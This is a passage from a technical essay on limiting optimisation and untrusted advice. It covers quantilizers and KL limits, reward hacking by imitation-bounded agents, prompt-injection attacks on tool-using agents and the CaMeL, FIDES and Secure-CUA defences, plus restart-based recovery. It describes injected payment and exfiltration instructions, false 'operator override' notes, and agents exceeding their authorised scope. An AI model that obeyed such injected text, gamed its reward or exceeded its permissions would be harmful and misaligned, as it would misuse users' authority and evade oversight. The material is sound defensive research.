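If the trusted policy causes harm once in a million decisions and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes harm at most once in 10,000. The proof doesn't use the score, so the bound holds even for a score written by an enemy. A system that instead takes the top-scoring action on a random 1% of decisions could cause harm once in 100. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way, according to *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked.

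The guarantee depends on the assumption that harm is never negative. Suppose half of the staff's replies each lose the firm €10 in goodwill, the other half each gain it €10, and the score measures neither effect. The average effect is zero, but a score that happens to favour the first half would produce an average loss of €10. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that the guarantee disappears if the unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad.

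### Single steps and whole plans

Over 1,000 decisions, the probability of harm is at most 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1, provided that the trusted policy's rate is at most one in a million in every state the quantilizer reaches. This condition can easily fail. Suppose harm requires three particular steps in a row, and the trusted policy takes each with a probability of 1%. It completes the sequence once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q = 0.01 is certain to take all three, and so cause harm, if the score ranks them first. The condition fails here because the trusted policy's chance of harm after the first two steps is 1%, far above one in a million.

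Quantilizing whole plans avoids this problem. The three-step plan has a probability of one in a million under the trusted policy, so a quantilizer that ranks complete plans picks it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. For a plan of 1,000 steps, if the trusted policy causes harm in at most one plan in 1,000, the limit is again 0.1. This version needs only the trusted policy's record over whole plans and makes no assumption about states that the trusted policy rarely reaches.

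Selecting among whole plans is also much less useful than selecting at each step. If a plan's score is the sum of 1,000 independent step scores of similar size, taking the best 1% of plans gains only about a thirtieth as much score as taking the best 1% at each step. Very few of the trusted policy's plans are good at most of their steps.

### Why an average limit allows rare harms

Developers of language models more often limit the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares each action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the trusted one. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over the actions the new policy takes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

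A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes no action more than 100 times as likely, so its KL divergence is at most ln 100, or 4.605 nats. But a policy that only has to keep its KL divergence within 4.605 can do far more harm. If it raises the probability of harm from one in a million to r and otherwise acts like the trusted policy, its divergence is

r × ln(r / 0.000001) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r) / 0.999999).

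At r = 0.38, this is 0.38 × 12.848 − 0.62 × 0.478 = 4.586, just within the budget. The same budget therefore allows a harm probability of about 0.38, compared with 0.0001 for the quantilizer.

Harm has become 380,000 times as likely, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 12.8. The KL divergence averages this value with the slightly negative logarithm for the 62% of occasions when nothing bad happens. To hold harm to one in 10,000 with a KL limit alone, the designer would need a budget of about 0.00036 nats, which would leave the policy almost unchanged.

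### When the trusted policy is only an imitation

Developers usually have only a model trained to imitate the trusted policy, not the policy itself. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent kept close to the imitator may still be far from the trusted policy. Suppose the staff never reveal a customer's password, but the imitator gives this a 1% chance because it hasn't seen enough to rule it out. An agent that reveals passwords 1% of the time can have a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite one from the staff. A quantilizer based on this imitator could reveal a password every time.

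Their main theorem implies that more training data may not solve the problem. It concerns an idealised imitator that considers every explanation of people's behaviour that can be written as a computer program, and gives more weight to shorter programs. For each explanation, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event E first happens, and from then on predicts that people will do whatever earns the most reward. Data from before E cannot distinguish the two. If the second program is n bits longer, it has at least 2⁻ⁿ times the weight of the first. An agent can therefore wait for E and then do whatever earns the most reward, while adding at most about 0.69n nats in total to its divergence from the imitator.

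How worrying the theorem is depends partly on n, which it doesn't specify. If the extra code took 1,000 bits, the bound on the divergence needed for the switch would be 693 nats, so a total limit of 20 nats might still prevent it. But the divergence needed doesn't grow with the agent's lifetime. If an agent were allowed 0.01 nats per step and could carry over what it didn't use, it would have enough after about 70,000 steps. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token (a word or piece of a word).

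An experiment with the language model Mixtral tested part of the argument. An agent played a teacher, and its reward was another model's score for how positive a simulated student's replies were. The experiment limited the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and silence earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent replies, because once a conversation contained several silences, Mixtral itself predicted more. With 10 nats, the agent also moved toward silence, but less successfully.

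A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that Mixtral would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers ignore their students even that often. A language model compared pairs of transcripts and judged unmodified Mixtral better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. The experiment shows that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, even within a small budget. It doesn't test whether the agent would wait for a new event and then seize control of its reward, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak for that.

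Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps every explanation of people's behavior that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. It uses the leftover probability to ask a person for help. As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic probability is never higher than the true one, so a KL limit measured against the imitator also holds against the people themselves. The same inequality would also repair the quantilizer's guarantee. However, nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic system, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to substitute a handful of models when mistakes could be catastrophic.

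### Scores with enormous errors

A KL limit can also fail when the trusted policy is known exactly, if the score contains very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true value plus error. It distinguishes *light-tailed* errors, where extreme values become rare very quickly, from *heavy-tailed* ones, where they don't.

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², so that one output in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time adds at least 10 to the average score, with a divergence of about 0.08 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, it still adds at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. A policy can therefore get an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence, while its true value is no better than the trusted policy's.

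A ratio limit of 100 would rule out both of these policies, because they make the extreme outputs at least 10,000 times as likely as the trusted policy does. Kwa and colleagues also study selecting only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value falls back to the trusted policy's level as the threshold rises. In that case, reducing q, which raises the threshold, permits more harm and eventually gives no improvement in average true value over the trusted policy.

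The evidence that current scores have heavy-tailed errors is weak. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sampled texts with two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the trusted policy by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Light tails guarantee a good result only if the error is independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think it often isn't in practice.

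### Later attempts to fix the score or the limit

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 change the method to address the same weaknesses. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses expert labels to correct the score before training. Experts usually check typical outputs, which rarely include those the score overrates. The paper's *envelope sampling* instead selects outputs that training might make common if the score were wrong by a plausible amount.

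In the simplified model used by Dandapanthula and colleagues, suppose 100 bad outputs together make up one in every 1,000 typical outputs, and the score rates them all above the good ones. The formulas imply that even if experts check 70,000 typical outputs, there is a 95% chance that at least a tenth of the trained model's outputs will still be bad once training optimizes the score strongly enough to expose its errors. With envelope sampling, about 1,500 labels are enough to correct the scores of all 100. The method also reduced the problem in tests on clinical notes and on flattering answers, where labelling typical outputs did not. It assumes that the score is within a known distance of the truth, which Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge developers usually can't verify. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of outputs that look unusual for the original model.

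Another common method, *best-of-N*, draws N outputs from the trusted policy and uses the one with the highest score. An output can be selected only if it is among the N draws, so it is at most N times as likely as under the trusted policy. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how true quality can rise as selection gets stronger and then fall past a threshold, and proposes hedging between the score and the original model.

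*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a softer rule for robots that choose among 75 candidate actions. The robot is more likely to choose a high-scoring action, but it doesn't always choose the top one. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely and had a violation rate of 10.3%.

| Error behind the scores | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, softer rule | Violations, top score | Violations, softer rule |
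|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted response too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Predicted response too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Random noise | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

The softer rule helped in all three cases, but the best degree of softness differed between them, and a very soft rule lost most of the gain. The theoretical limit is not useful here because 75 times a violation rate of 10.3% is far above 100%. Limits of this kind are useful only when the trusted policy is already very safe.

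Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, choose the limit from data. They start near the safe policy and gradually loosen a cap on the probability ratio. At each step, they estimate the risk by reweighting the safe policy's past results, and they stop before the estimate exceeds the user's tolerance. In a test on designing molecular sequences, over 80% of proposals soon became infeasible without control. Moderate control kept the share of infeasible proposals within the chosen tolerance and slightly improved the best designs, because the system wasted fewer trials.

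The cap alone does not limit harm. Suppose the safe policy takes a risky action 1% of the time and the new policy takes it 99.9% of the time. A cap of 2 reduces the risky action's probability to 2%, but the only other action has a probability of just 0.1%. When the method rescales the two to add up to 100%, the risky action gets 95%, which is 95 times its probability under the safe policy. The guarantee comes from the risk estimate, which accounts for the rescaling.

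That estimate works much better for common harms than for rare ones. To be cautious, it includes one hypothetical harmful result with the largest possible weight. If that weight is 100 and the average is 1, certifying a risk of one in 10,000 takes about a million past results. The tolerances in Prinster and colleagues' tests were much looser, such as 20% in one and over 60% in another. Their guarantee also holds only on average across situations, and only if the mix of situations stays the same.

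### Unsafe in new situations, or too weak to help

The main objection to all these limits is that the trusted policy may not deserve the trust. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from. Staff who have handled ordinary complaints for years may have no safe habits for a data breach. If one in 100 of their decisions during the breach caused harm, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause harm every time. Even in ordinary conditions, someone would have to observe about 3 million decisions without harm to be 95% confident that the harm rate is no higher than one in a million.

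The limit also applies to good results. If the staff would find an excellent solution once in a million attempts, the quantilizer finds it at most once in 10,000. If they would find it once in 100, the quantilizer could find it every time. The method is therefore most useful for making people's better work more common, and much less useful for producing work that people almost never manage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that limiting the amount of optimisation would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

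Carey's experiments give some support to both sides. He trained programs on recorded play in three simulated games, each with a misleading score. The programs that maximised the score exploited it and did badly at the real task, while the quantilizers did better. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the recordings in only one game, about a hopping robot, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was pinball, the only game in which the theory gave a guarantee. The best 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four recordings, which may have been too few to learn from.

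A firm could try to get around the weakness by treating each improved system as the trusted policy for the next. Prinster and colleagues allow this if the earlier system's risk is acceptable. The firm would have to measure the harm rate again in every round, because the permitted ratios multiply. After three rounds with q = 0.01, an action can be a million times as likely as it was for the original staff.

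## Language-model agents whose text triggers actions

A quantilizer limits how often an agent takes a harmful action, but it can't rule out an action that the trusted policy sometimes takes. Stricter limits are possible for a language model because it produces only text, and the ordinary software that turns this text into an action can also block the action. An *agent* here is a program that repeatedly gets the next step from a language model and carries it out with *tools*, such as functions that read email or send money.

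### From a request to a payment

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to pay her roofer's latest invoice and to email a summary of it to her accountant. The assistant has three tools: one reads email, one sends email and one makes payments. The software combines Maria's request, the developer's instructions and a description of the tools into a single text, and sends it to the model. The model returns more text, in an agreed format:

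`read_email(from="roofer", newest=1)`

Nothing has happened yet. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, stress that a tool call is a sequence of tokens like any other output, and that the application is responsible for running it or not. A *parser*, which is ordinary code, recognises the format and separates the tool's name from its *arguments*, the values in brackets. A permission check then passes or blocks the call. If the call passes, the tool fetches the email, and the software adds it to the text and sends everything back to the model. The model's next output might be

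`pay(account="roofer", amount=480)`

and the same steps move €480 out of Maria's account.

| Step | In the example | What a hostile email can change |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Maria asks for a payment and a summary | Nothing |
| First model output | A call to read the email | Nothing, since the model hasn't read it yet |
| Retrieved text | The email joins the model's input | Everything the email contains |
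| Second model output | A call to pay €480 | The tool and every argument |
| Parser | Splits the call into tool and arguments | Nothing, but it parses bad calls as readily as good ones |
| Permission check | Passes or blocks the call | Nothing, if its rules lie outside the model |
| Effect | The money leaves | Whatever the check lets through |

The model's output becomes a command when the software runs the call. The email's text can influence that command once it is in the model's input. In the notation of the control loop, the proposed call is the advice a, and the parser, check and tool together are g. The assistant's permitted authority is the set of calls that the check would allow, whatever the model writes.

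### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Suppose the email also contains a line asking the assistant to transfer €4,000 to another account before it pays the invoice. The model gets this line and Maria's request in one text, and it may act on both. *Prompt injection* means writing text that makes a model follow instructions its user didn't intend. It is *indirect* when the attacker puts the text in something the model will read while working, such as an email or a web page.

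Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) credits the programmer Simon Willison with identifying prompt injection in 2022. It attributes the problem to language models having no separate paths for data and commands, and no way to mark some tokens as having more authority than others. Putting marks around the email doesn't solve this, because an attacker can write the same marks. Developers can train a model to ignore injected instructions or filter its input, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) notes that these defences generally depend on learned behaviour and give no firm guarantee.

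The person who wrote the extra line has no access to Maria's bank account, but the assistant does. The assistant is a *confused deputy*, the computer-security term for a program misled into using its permissions by someone who lacks them. Checking only whether the assistant may make payments doesn't help, because Maria gave it that permission. The check also has to account for who influenced this particular payment.

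The Schneier on Security essay suggests that prompt injection may be unsolvable in today's language models, and objects that using two models instead of one doubles the attack surface. This objection is strong if the second model's job is to recognise attacks, but much weaker if the designer expects attackers to fool that model and gives it no tools.

### Limits outside the model

Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, argue that safety has to come from the software around an agent, because a prompt can't guarantee good behaviour. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so the software has to check them before they are carried out.

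*Least privilege* means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. An assistant that summarises email should have no payment tool, and Maria's assistant could have one that pays at most €500 a day. In 2026, AI agents reached systems outside their authorised scope, so a designer shouldn't count on an agent to respect a limit that no software enforces. Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent that finds new tools as it works since, as Steinder and Franke point out, nobody can list its permissions in advance. It also can't fully protect Maria, because her task needs the same permission the attacker wants to misuse.

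*Typed arguments* restrict the form of a value. If the software accepts only a number for the amount, a sentence of instructions from the email can't pass through that argument. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information and a choice among eight options at most three, while free text has no such limit.

A designer can also have the model commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted data, so that an email it reads later cannot add a step. When some untrusted data has to be used, *labels* help by recording where a value came from and who may read it. The software copies these labels to everything it computes from that value and checks them before running a tool.

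### CaMeL and FIDES on Maria's request

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, relies mainly on a fixed plan. As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it, a *privileged* model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a program that sets out the whole task. For Maria's request, a simplified version might be:

```
email   = read_email(from="roofer", newest=1)
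amount  = ask("What is the total?", email, type=number)
summary = ask("Summarise this invoice.", email)
pay(account=saved_payee("roofer"), amount=amount)
send_email(to=saved_contact("accountant"), body=summary)
```

The `ask` function sends the email to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools. The extra line may well fool this model, but the model can return only a value for `amount` or `summary`. The software runs only these five lines, so the email can't add a transfer. If the program contained an "if", the email could affect which branch runs but couldn't add one. This design differs from certified speculative execution, where a checker tests steps that an untrusted source has already drafted.

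The email can still raise the amount from 480 to 4,800. CaMeL therefore tracks which data each value depends on, and a designer can add rules for particular tools. One rule might block sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. Another might block payments over €500 when the amount comes from an email.

A fixed plan is awkward when the next step depends on what the email contains. FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan one step at a time and uses labels to track which data is untrusted. When an email arrives, FIDES puts its untrusted parts in variables and shows the planning model only their names. The model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing the contents, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. For example, it can request a yes-or-no answer on whether the email contains an invoice and see only that answer.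 If the planning model reads the email itself, FIDES treats everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted and can block payments from then on.

Each FIDES label records a value's *integrity* (whether someone untrusted could have influenced it) and its *confidentiality* (who may read it). When the software combines two values, the result carries the restrictions of both. If Maria and the roofer may read one document, and Maria and her accountant may read another, only Maria may read a text based on both.

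A useful rule for sending email is to require that the decision to send and the recipient be trusted, but allow untrusted text in the body. Maria named her accountant, so the summary can go there. The extra line can't redirect it, but could still make it wrong. A strict confidentiality rule would block the summary because the accountant wasn't one of the email's original readers. The designer could waive that rule when the call depends only on trusted input, because Maria asked for it.

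FIDES doesn't hide what someone can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If Maria asks the agent to send the roofer a thank-you note only when her balance is above €10,000, he learns something about her balance when the note arrives.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and chat software. The attack counts below exclude cases that the benchmark wrongly scored as successes. The task figures are unweighted averages of the rates in the four environments.

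| Agent | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 84% |
| Label checks, without variables | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with label checks off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with label checks on | 0 | 50% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES has a task completion rate about 8 percentage points higher than a basic agent under the same checks. Its rate is 34 points lower than that of an undefended agent, which is the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to add any defence. A better model reduces this loss. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

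The zero is also easier to achieve on a benchmark than in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels covered every attack in the test. A designer protecting a real mailbox has no list of future attacks, and labels based on known attacks can miss data that an attacker controls. Their labels treated the amounts of past bank transactions as trusted, for example, although whoever sends a payment chooses its amount.

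*AutoDojo* (2026) reports results for CaMeL and a related defence, DRIFT, on three of AgentDojo's environments. Across nine combinations of defence and model, attacks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time, compared with up to 50.4% for an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without attacks, the defended agents completed between 26% and 67% of tasks, and the undefended Gemini completed 63%. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, for the median task, CaMeL needed 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

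CaMeL's guarantee covers only a single agent. Suppose Maria's assistant sends a separate email agent a message that says "Send this to the accountant" and includes the summary. The email agent treats the whole message as coming from its user, so an instruction hidden in the summary can shape its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each used CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, but someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The last agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outsider.

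They propose passing instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and 0.0% with separate channels. Separate channels improved the result by only 0.2 percentage points, so the demonstrated attack is better evidence that agents need them than the benchmark is.

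### When the email has to choose the payee

So far, the roofer's account number has come from Maria's saved payees. If she has never paid him before, the number appears only in his invoice, so untrusted data has to determine where the money goes. The CaMeL program would then include a line that uses the quarantined model to extract the account number. An attacker who sends a convincing false invoice gets paid without injecting any instructions or altering the program.

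FIDES can block the payment because the account number is untrusted, but then an honest roofer doesn't get paid either. Conflicts like this account for much of the drop in task success. In 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent has to choose its next action based on data it has read, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Many banking tasks require it to read a file and follow the instructions inside. The agent completed 99% of banking tasks without a defence and 53% with FIDES.

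A designer can let untrusted data choose within limits. If the email can select only from eight payees Maria has approved, a false invoice can at worst send money to the wrong supplier. Caps on each payment and on the daily total limit how much can be lost. For a new payee, someone has to check the account number against a source the email's sender doesn't control, perhaps by phoning the roofer on a number Maria already had. Asking Maria to approve every payment is simpler, but Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests, and attackers can also deceive the person who approves them.

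Typed arguments help less with this problem than they appear to. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, because one bit can hardly carry an instruction. But if the question is whether to refund a customer €10,000, that bit determines whether the whole amount is paid, so the answer would have a realised authority of 1 in the earlier counterfactual test. Limiting the number of bits limits how many different things an attacker can make the agent do, but the attacker may need only one.

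### Agents that operate a screen

Some agents use a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Untrusted content can mislead them in two ways. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a shop owner who wants a customer's review copied into a product's Description field. The review might contain an instruction to use the Title field instead, which the model might obey. Or the model might correctly choose the Description field, but a misleading advertisement might make it click on the Title field.

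An agent can follow a fixed plan and still click the wrong button. Choudhary and colleagues attacked CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for computer use, while it was carrying out a plan to upvote a post. In 4 of 5 runs, misleading content on the page made it click the downvote button of a different post, even though the program followed its intended steps.

Secure-CUA covers the untrusted parts of the screen with labelled placeholders before the planning model sees it. The model then writes a short program for a single action. In the shop owner's case, the program requests the text of the review and types it into the Description field. An isolated model reads the review, and another model locates the Description field on the covered screen. Neither the planning model nor the locating model sees the review's text. The software checks that the element at that location accepts typing before inserting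 the review. The planning model then gets a new screen, again with the untrusted parts covered, and writes a program for the next action.

Choudhary and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, untrusted content can influence an action only in ways its program permits. One assumption is that the software covers everything an attacker can control. They wrote the covering rules by hand, and a rule that missed the advertisement would leave the agent open to it.

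They tested how much useful work the design prevents, using 400 web tasks, three models and five runs of each task, with no attacks.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.12% | About a third of Secure-CUA's |
| CaMeL-CUA | 13.17% | 408 seconds |
| Secure-CUA | 53.55% | 426 seconds |

The average loss was 1.6 points, but results varied widely. Secure-CUA raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's success by 20.4 points on one website and lowered Claude Opus 5's by as much as 13.4 points on another. The comparison with CaMeL-CUA isn't entirely fair, because CaMeL-CUA used the older GPT-5 to write its plans while Secure-CUA used newer models. CaMeL-CUA also has to plan the whole task before it sees a page, which probably explains more of the gap than the difference in models. The task results don't include attacks, so the case for Secure-CUA's security depends on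 the proof.

The proof doesn't guarantee that the isolated model's answers are correct. In Secure-CUA, the model answered 11 questions per task on average, and about half of the answers were yes or no, a number or a choice from a list, which a program can use to decide what to do next. Even if six answers in a task were only yes or no, an attacker who controlled them could choose among 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Limiting each answer therefore has the same weakness as capping each step without capping the total.

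### Checking a proposal against evidence

CaMeL, FIDES and Secure-CUA control what untrusted text can influence, but they don't establish whether an action would help. Özgüler (2026), in *Securing quantum error correction against misleading advice from AI agents*, tests a way to check this. A quantum computer's stored information picks up errors, so its controller takes measurements called *syndromes* and applies a recovery operation based on them. In Özgüler's simulations, a language model proposes changes to this operation. An attacker can write notes that the model reads, but can't alter the measurements or the *evaluator*, a separate program that decides whether a proposal takes effect.

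The main experiment uses a *toric code*, which here spreads two quantum bits over 18 physical ones. The noise rotates each physical bit slightly in one of two directions. Özgüler proves that both directions produce the same pattern of syndromes, however long the controller monitors them, even though they need opposite corrections. For a rotation of 0.10 radians over 300 rounds, the *infidelity*, an error measure that is 0 for perfect storage, is 0.132 with the existing recovery. The right correction reduces it to 0.0007, and the opposite correction raises it to 0.414.

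To find the direction, the controller sends known test states through the same noise and measures each one at the end. One of the two outcomes then occurs 64.7% of the time if the rotation is in one direction, and 35.3% if it is in the other. The evaluator works out which rotations fit 8,192 such tests and calculates the worst effect that the proposed correction could have on any of them. It then adds an allowance for changes in the noise since the tests, and accepts the proposal only if

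worst change in infidelity + 10,800 × v × A ≤ −0.001

where v is the fastest rate at which the noise is assumed to change, 0.000001 radians per unit of time, and A is the time from the start of the tests to the end of use. The model's accuracy doesn't appear anywhere in this rule.

The adviser was Qwen3:8b, a small language model running locally. With honest notes, it made a useful proposal in all 12 cases, and the evaluator accepted 8. With a note that falsely claimed an urgent override by the operator, it proposed the wrong correction in all 12 cases. The evaluator rejected all 12 corrections, each of which would have done harm.

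Özgüler repeated the test on a *surface code*, a related way to protect quantum information, with noise that also changed during the calibration tests. A misleading note again led the model to propose the worst available change in all 12 cases. A rule that checked only whether a proposal belonged to the right job let through 6 measurably harmful changes, while every rule that used evidence rejected all 12. Under honest advice, the strictest rule accepted only 4 of the 12 proposals, though all were useful. A slightly looser rule, which counted time from the end of the calibration tests, accepted 6. The 12 cases combined four simulated workloads with three amounts of calibration data, so 4 in 12 is a very rough estimate of how much useful advice a rule that strict would accept.

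The strict rules therefore turned away a third of the useful proposals in one experiment and two thirds in the other. Each rejection left the existing recovery in place, so the cost was a missed improvement. Much of this cost came from imprecise estimates of how fast evidence goes out of date. In the toric experiment, a delay of 30 time units adds at least

10,800 × 0.000001 × 30 = 0.324

to the estimated infidelity. At a rotation of 0.10 radians, the right correction improves infidelity by only about 0.13, so it can't pass. The evaluator rejected all 12 delayed proposals, although all 12 were still useful. Özgüler then derived a more precise factor of about 123 for this type of noise. It reduces the allowance to about 0.004, and in a replay of the same cases the evaluator accepted all 12 and still blocked the harmful proposals.

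Another test shows how cautious the original factor was. Approvals expired after 6 to 25 time units, but the corrections didn't become harmful until at least 46,500 units had passed. The time allowance was still necessary, because a rule without it eventually accepted harmful changes in 16 of 24 cases. A designer who finds a limit too restrictive may do better to improve the estimate behind it than to relax the limit.

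The evaluator's protection depends on whether its assumption about the noise holds. When Özgüler reversed the rotation abruptly after the calibration tests, the full rule accepted 8 harmful changes because the calibration data, though genuine, no longer described the machine. The toric experiment also assumes error-free measurements and corrections, which real quantum hardware doesn't have.

An attacker can also prevent maintenance jobs from being completed, even if no harmful change is accepted. In a separate set of 18 jobs, where the model had to obtain missing calibration data or replace old data, Qwen completed 12 with honest notes and none with misleading ones. A larger model, GPT-OSS:20b, completed 12 with honest notes and 8 with misleading ones. An attacker who adapted to its replies still got it to propose harmful changes in 12 of 24 cases within three attempts, but the evidence checks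 blocked those too.

A simple program that followed the evaluator's ranking of the options and ignored the notes did at least as well as the language model. In the toric experiment, the program got 8 useful changes accepted, even when the notes were misleading. The language model had already received the same ranking, so in these experiments using it gave attackers a way to interfere and provided no measured benefit.

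## Stopping, restoring and trusting again after bad advice

Every limit on advice rests on assumptions, and some of them will fail. For example, the quantum evaluator accepted eight harmful corrections when the noise reversed after its calibration tests. When an assumption fails, someone has to notice the bad advice, withdraw the source's authority, restore whatever the advice damaged, and decide whether to follow the source again. Completing one of these steps doesn't guarantee the next. The pilots of flight 302 apparently cut off the motor, but that didn't move the stabilizer back.

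### The time budget

Let T_leave be the shortest time in which permitted advice and allowed disturbances could push a system out of its recoverable set. Let T_notice be the longest time that bad advice could go unnoticed, and T_switch the time the fallback needs to take over. The system stays recoverable if

T_leave > T_notice + T_switch.

Suppose a larger version of the tank has 60 cm between the water and the rim, and the valve fills it at 6 cm a minute. If bad advice keeps the valve open, the water reaches the rim in 60/6 = 10 minutes. Once running, the pump removes 10 cm a minute, so it can lower the water from any level below the rim even if the valve stays open. But the pump takes 2 minutes to start, so checks can be at most 8 minutes apart. With checks exactly 8 minutes apart, the water could reach the rim just as the pump starts, so a careful owner would check slightly more often.

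| Cap on the valve (cm a minute) | Time to reach the rim | Longest gap between checks | Longest gap if rain adds 3 cm a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 58 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 3 | 20 minutes | 18 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 6 | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The smaller tank from the earlier examples has only 12 cm to spare. The valve can use that up in the 2 minutes the pump takes to start, so even an instant alarm would come too late.

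These figures assume that a check detects bad advice as soon as it happens. If the check only responds to a rise of 30 cm, the level could be just under that at one check and keep climbing until the next. With g minutes between checks, the water rises by up to 30 + 6g cm before the alarm and 12 cm more while the pump starts. The total must stay within 60 cm, so g can be at most 3.

*A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of sum to compare at least ten designs for surviving attacks. One of them, BFT++, runs several controllers whose software differs in layout, so an attack that works on one crashes another, and the crash serves as the alarm. In the worst case, the crash comes after two control intervals and restoring the controllers from a backup takes two more, so the machine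 must tolerate four intervals of bad inputs. This alarm is fast, but it wouldn't help against a learned model that recommends the wrong valve setting in the right format, because the recommendation wouldn't crash any of the controllers.

### Restarting before it is too late

A designer can withdraw authority on a schedule instead of relying on an alarm. Abdi, Chen and colleagues do this in *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks* (2018) by regularly restarting the computer that controls a machine.

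After each restart, the computer loads its software from read-only memory and keeps its network connections closed. A simple safety controller steadies the machine while another program calculates the *safety window*, which is how long the machine would stay recoverable under the worst inputs its actuators can produce. The program subtracts the time a restart takes and sends the result to a separate timer. The timer accepts only one setting per restart, so an intruder can't postpone the next restart. The computer then opens its connections and starts the main controller, which runs until the timer restarts the computer.

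To find the window, the program picks a candidate time and computes every state the machine could reach by then under any inputs. It checks that none of those states is unsafe and that the safety controller could bring the machine back from every end state. If both checks pass, the program tries a longer time. Otherwise, it tries a shorter one. The method overestimates the reachable states, so any error makes the window too short rather than too long.

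Suppose the tank's computer and pump together take 2 minutes to restart. When the water is 60 cm below the rim, the window is 10 minutes, so the timer restarts the computer after 8 minutes. At 30 cm, it restarts the computer after 3 minutes. At 12 cm or less, no timer setting is safe, so the safety controller stays in control until it has lowered the water.

Abdi and colleagues tested the method on a laboratory helicopter with two motors and on a simulated warehouse whose temperature had to stay between 20°C and 30°C. A restart took up to 0.39 seconds. They also built a version that avoids most restarts by switching to an isolated part of the processor, which can take over in about 12 microseconds.

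| | Helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safety window | 1.23 seconds | 6,235 seconds |
| Share of time the main controller runs, with restarts | 51.2% | 99.9% |
| Same, with the isolated processor | 85.1% | 99.9% |

Restarts therefore took up almost none of the warehouse's useful time and about half of the helicopter's. The helicopter's two percentages are averages over different sets of states, because the faster switch let the main controller run in many states where restarts were too slow.

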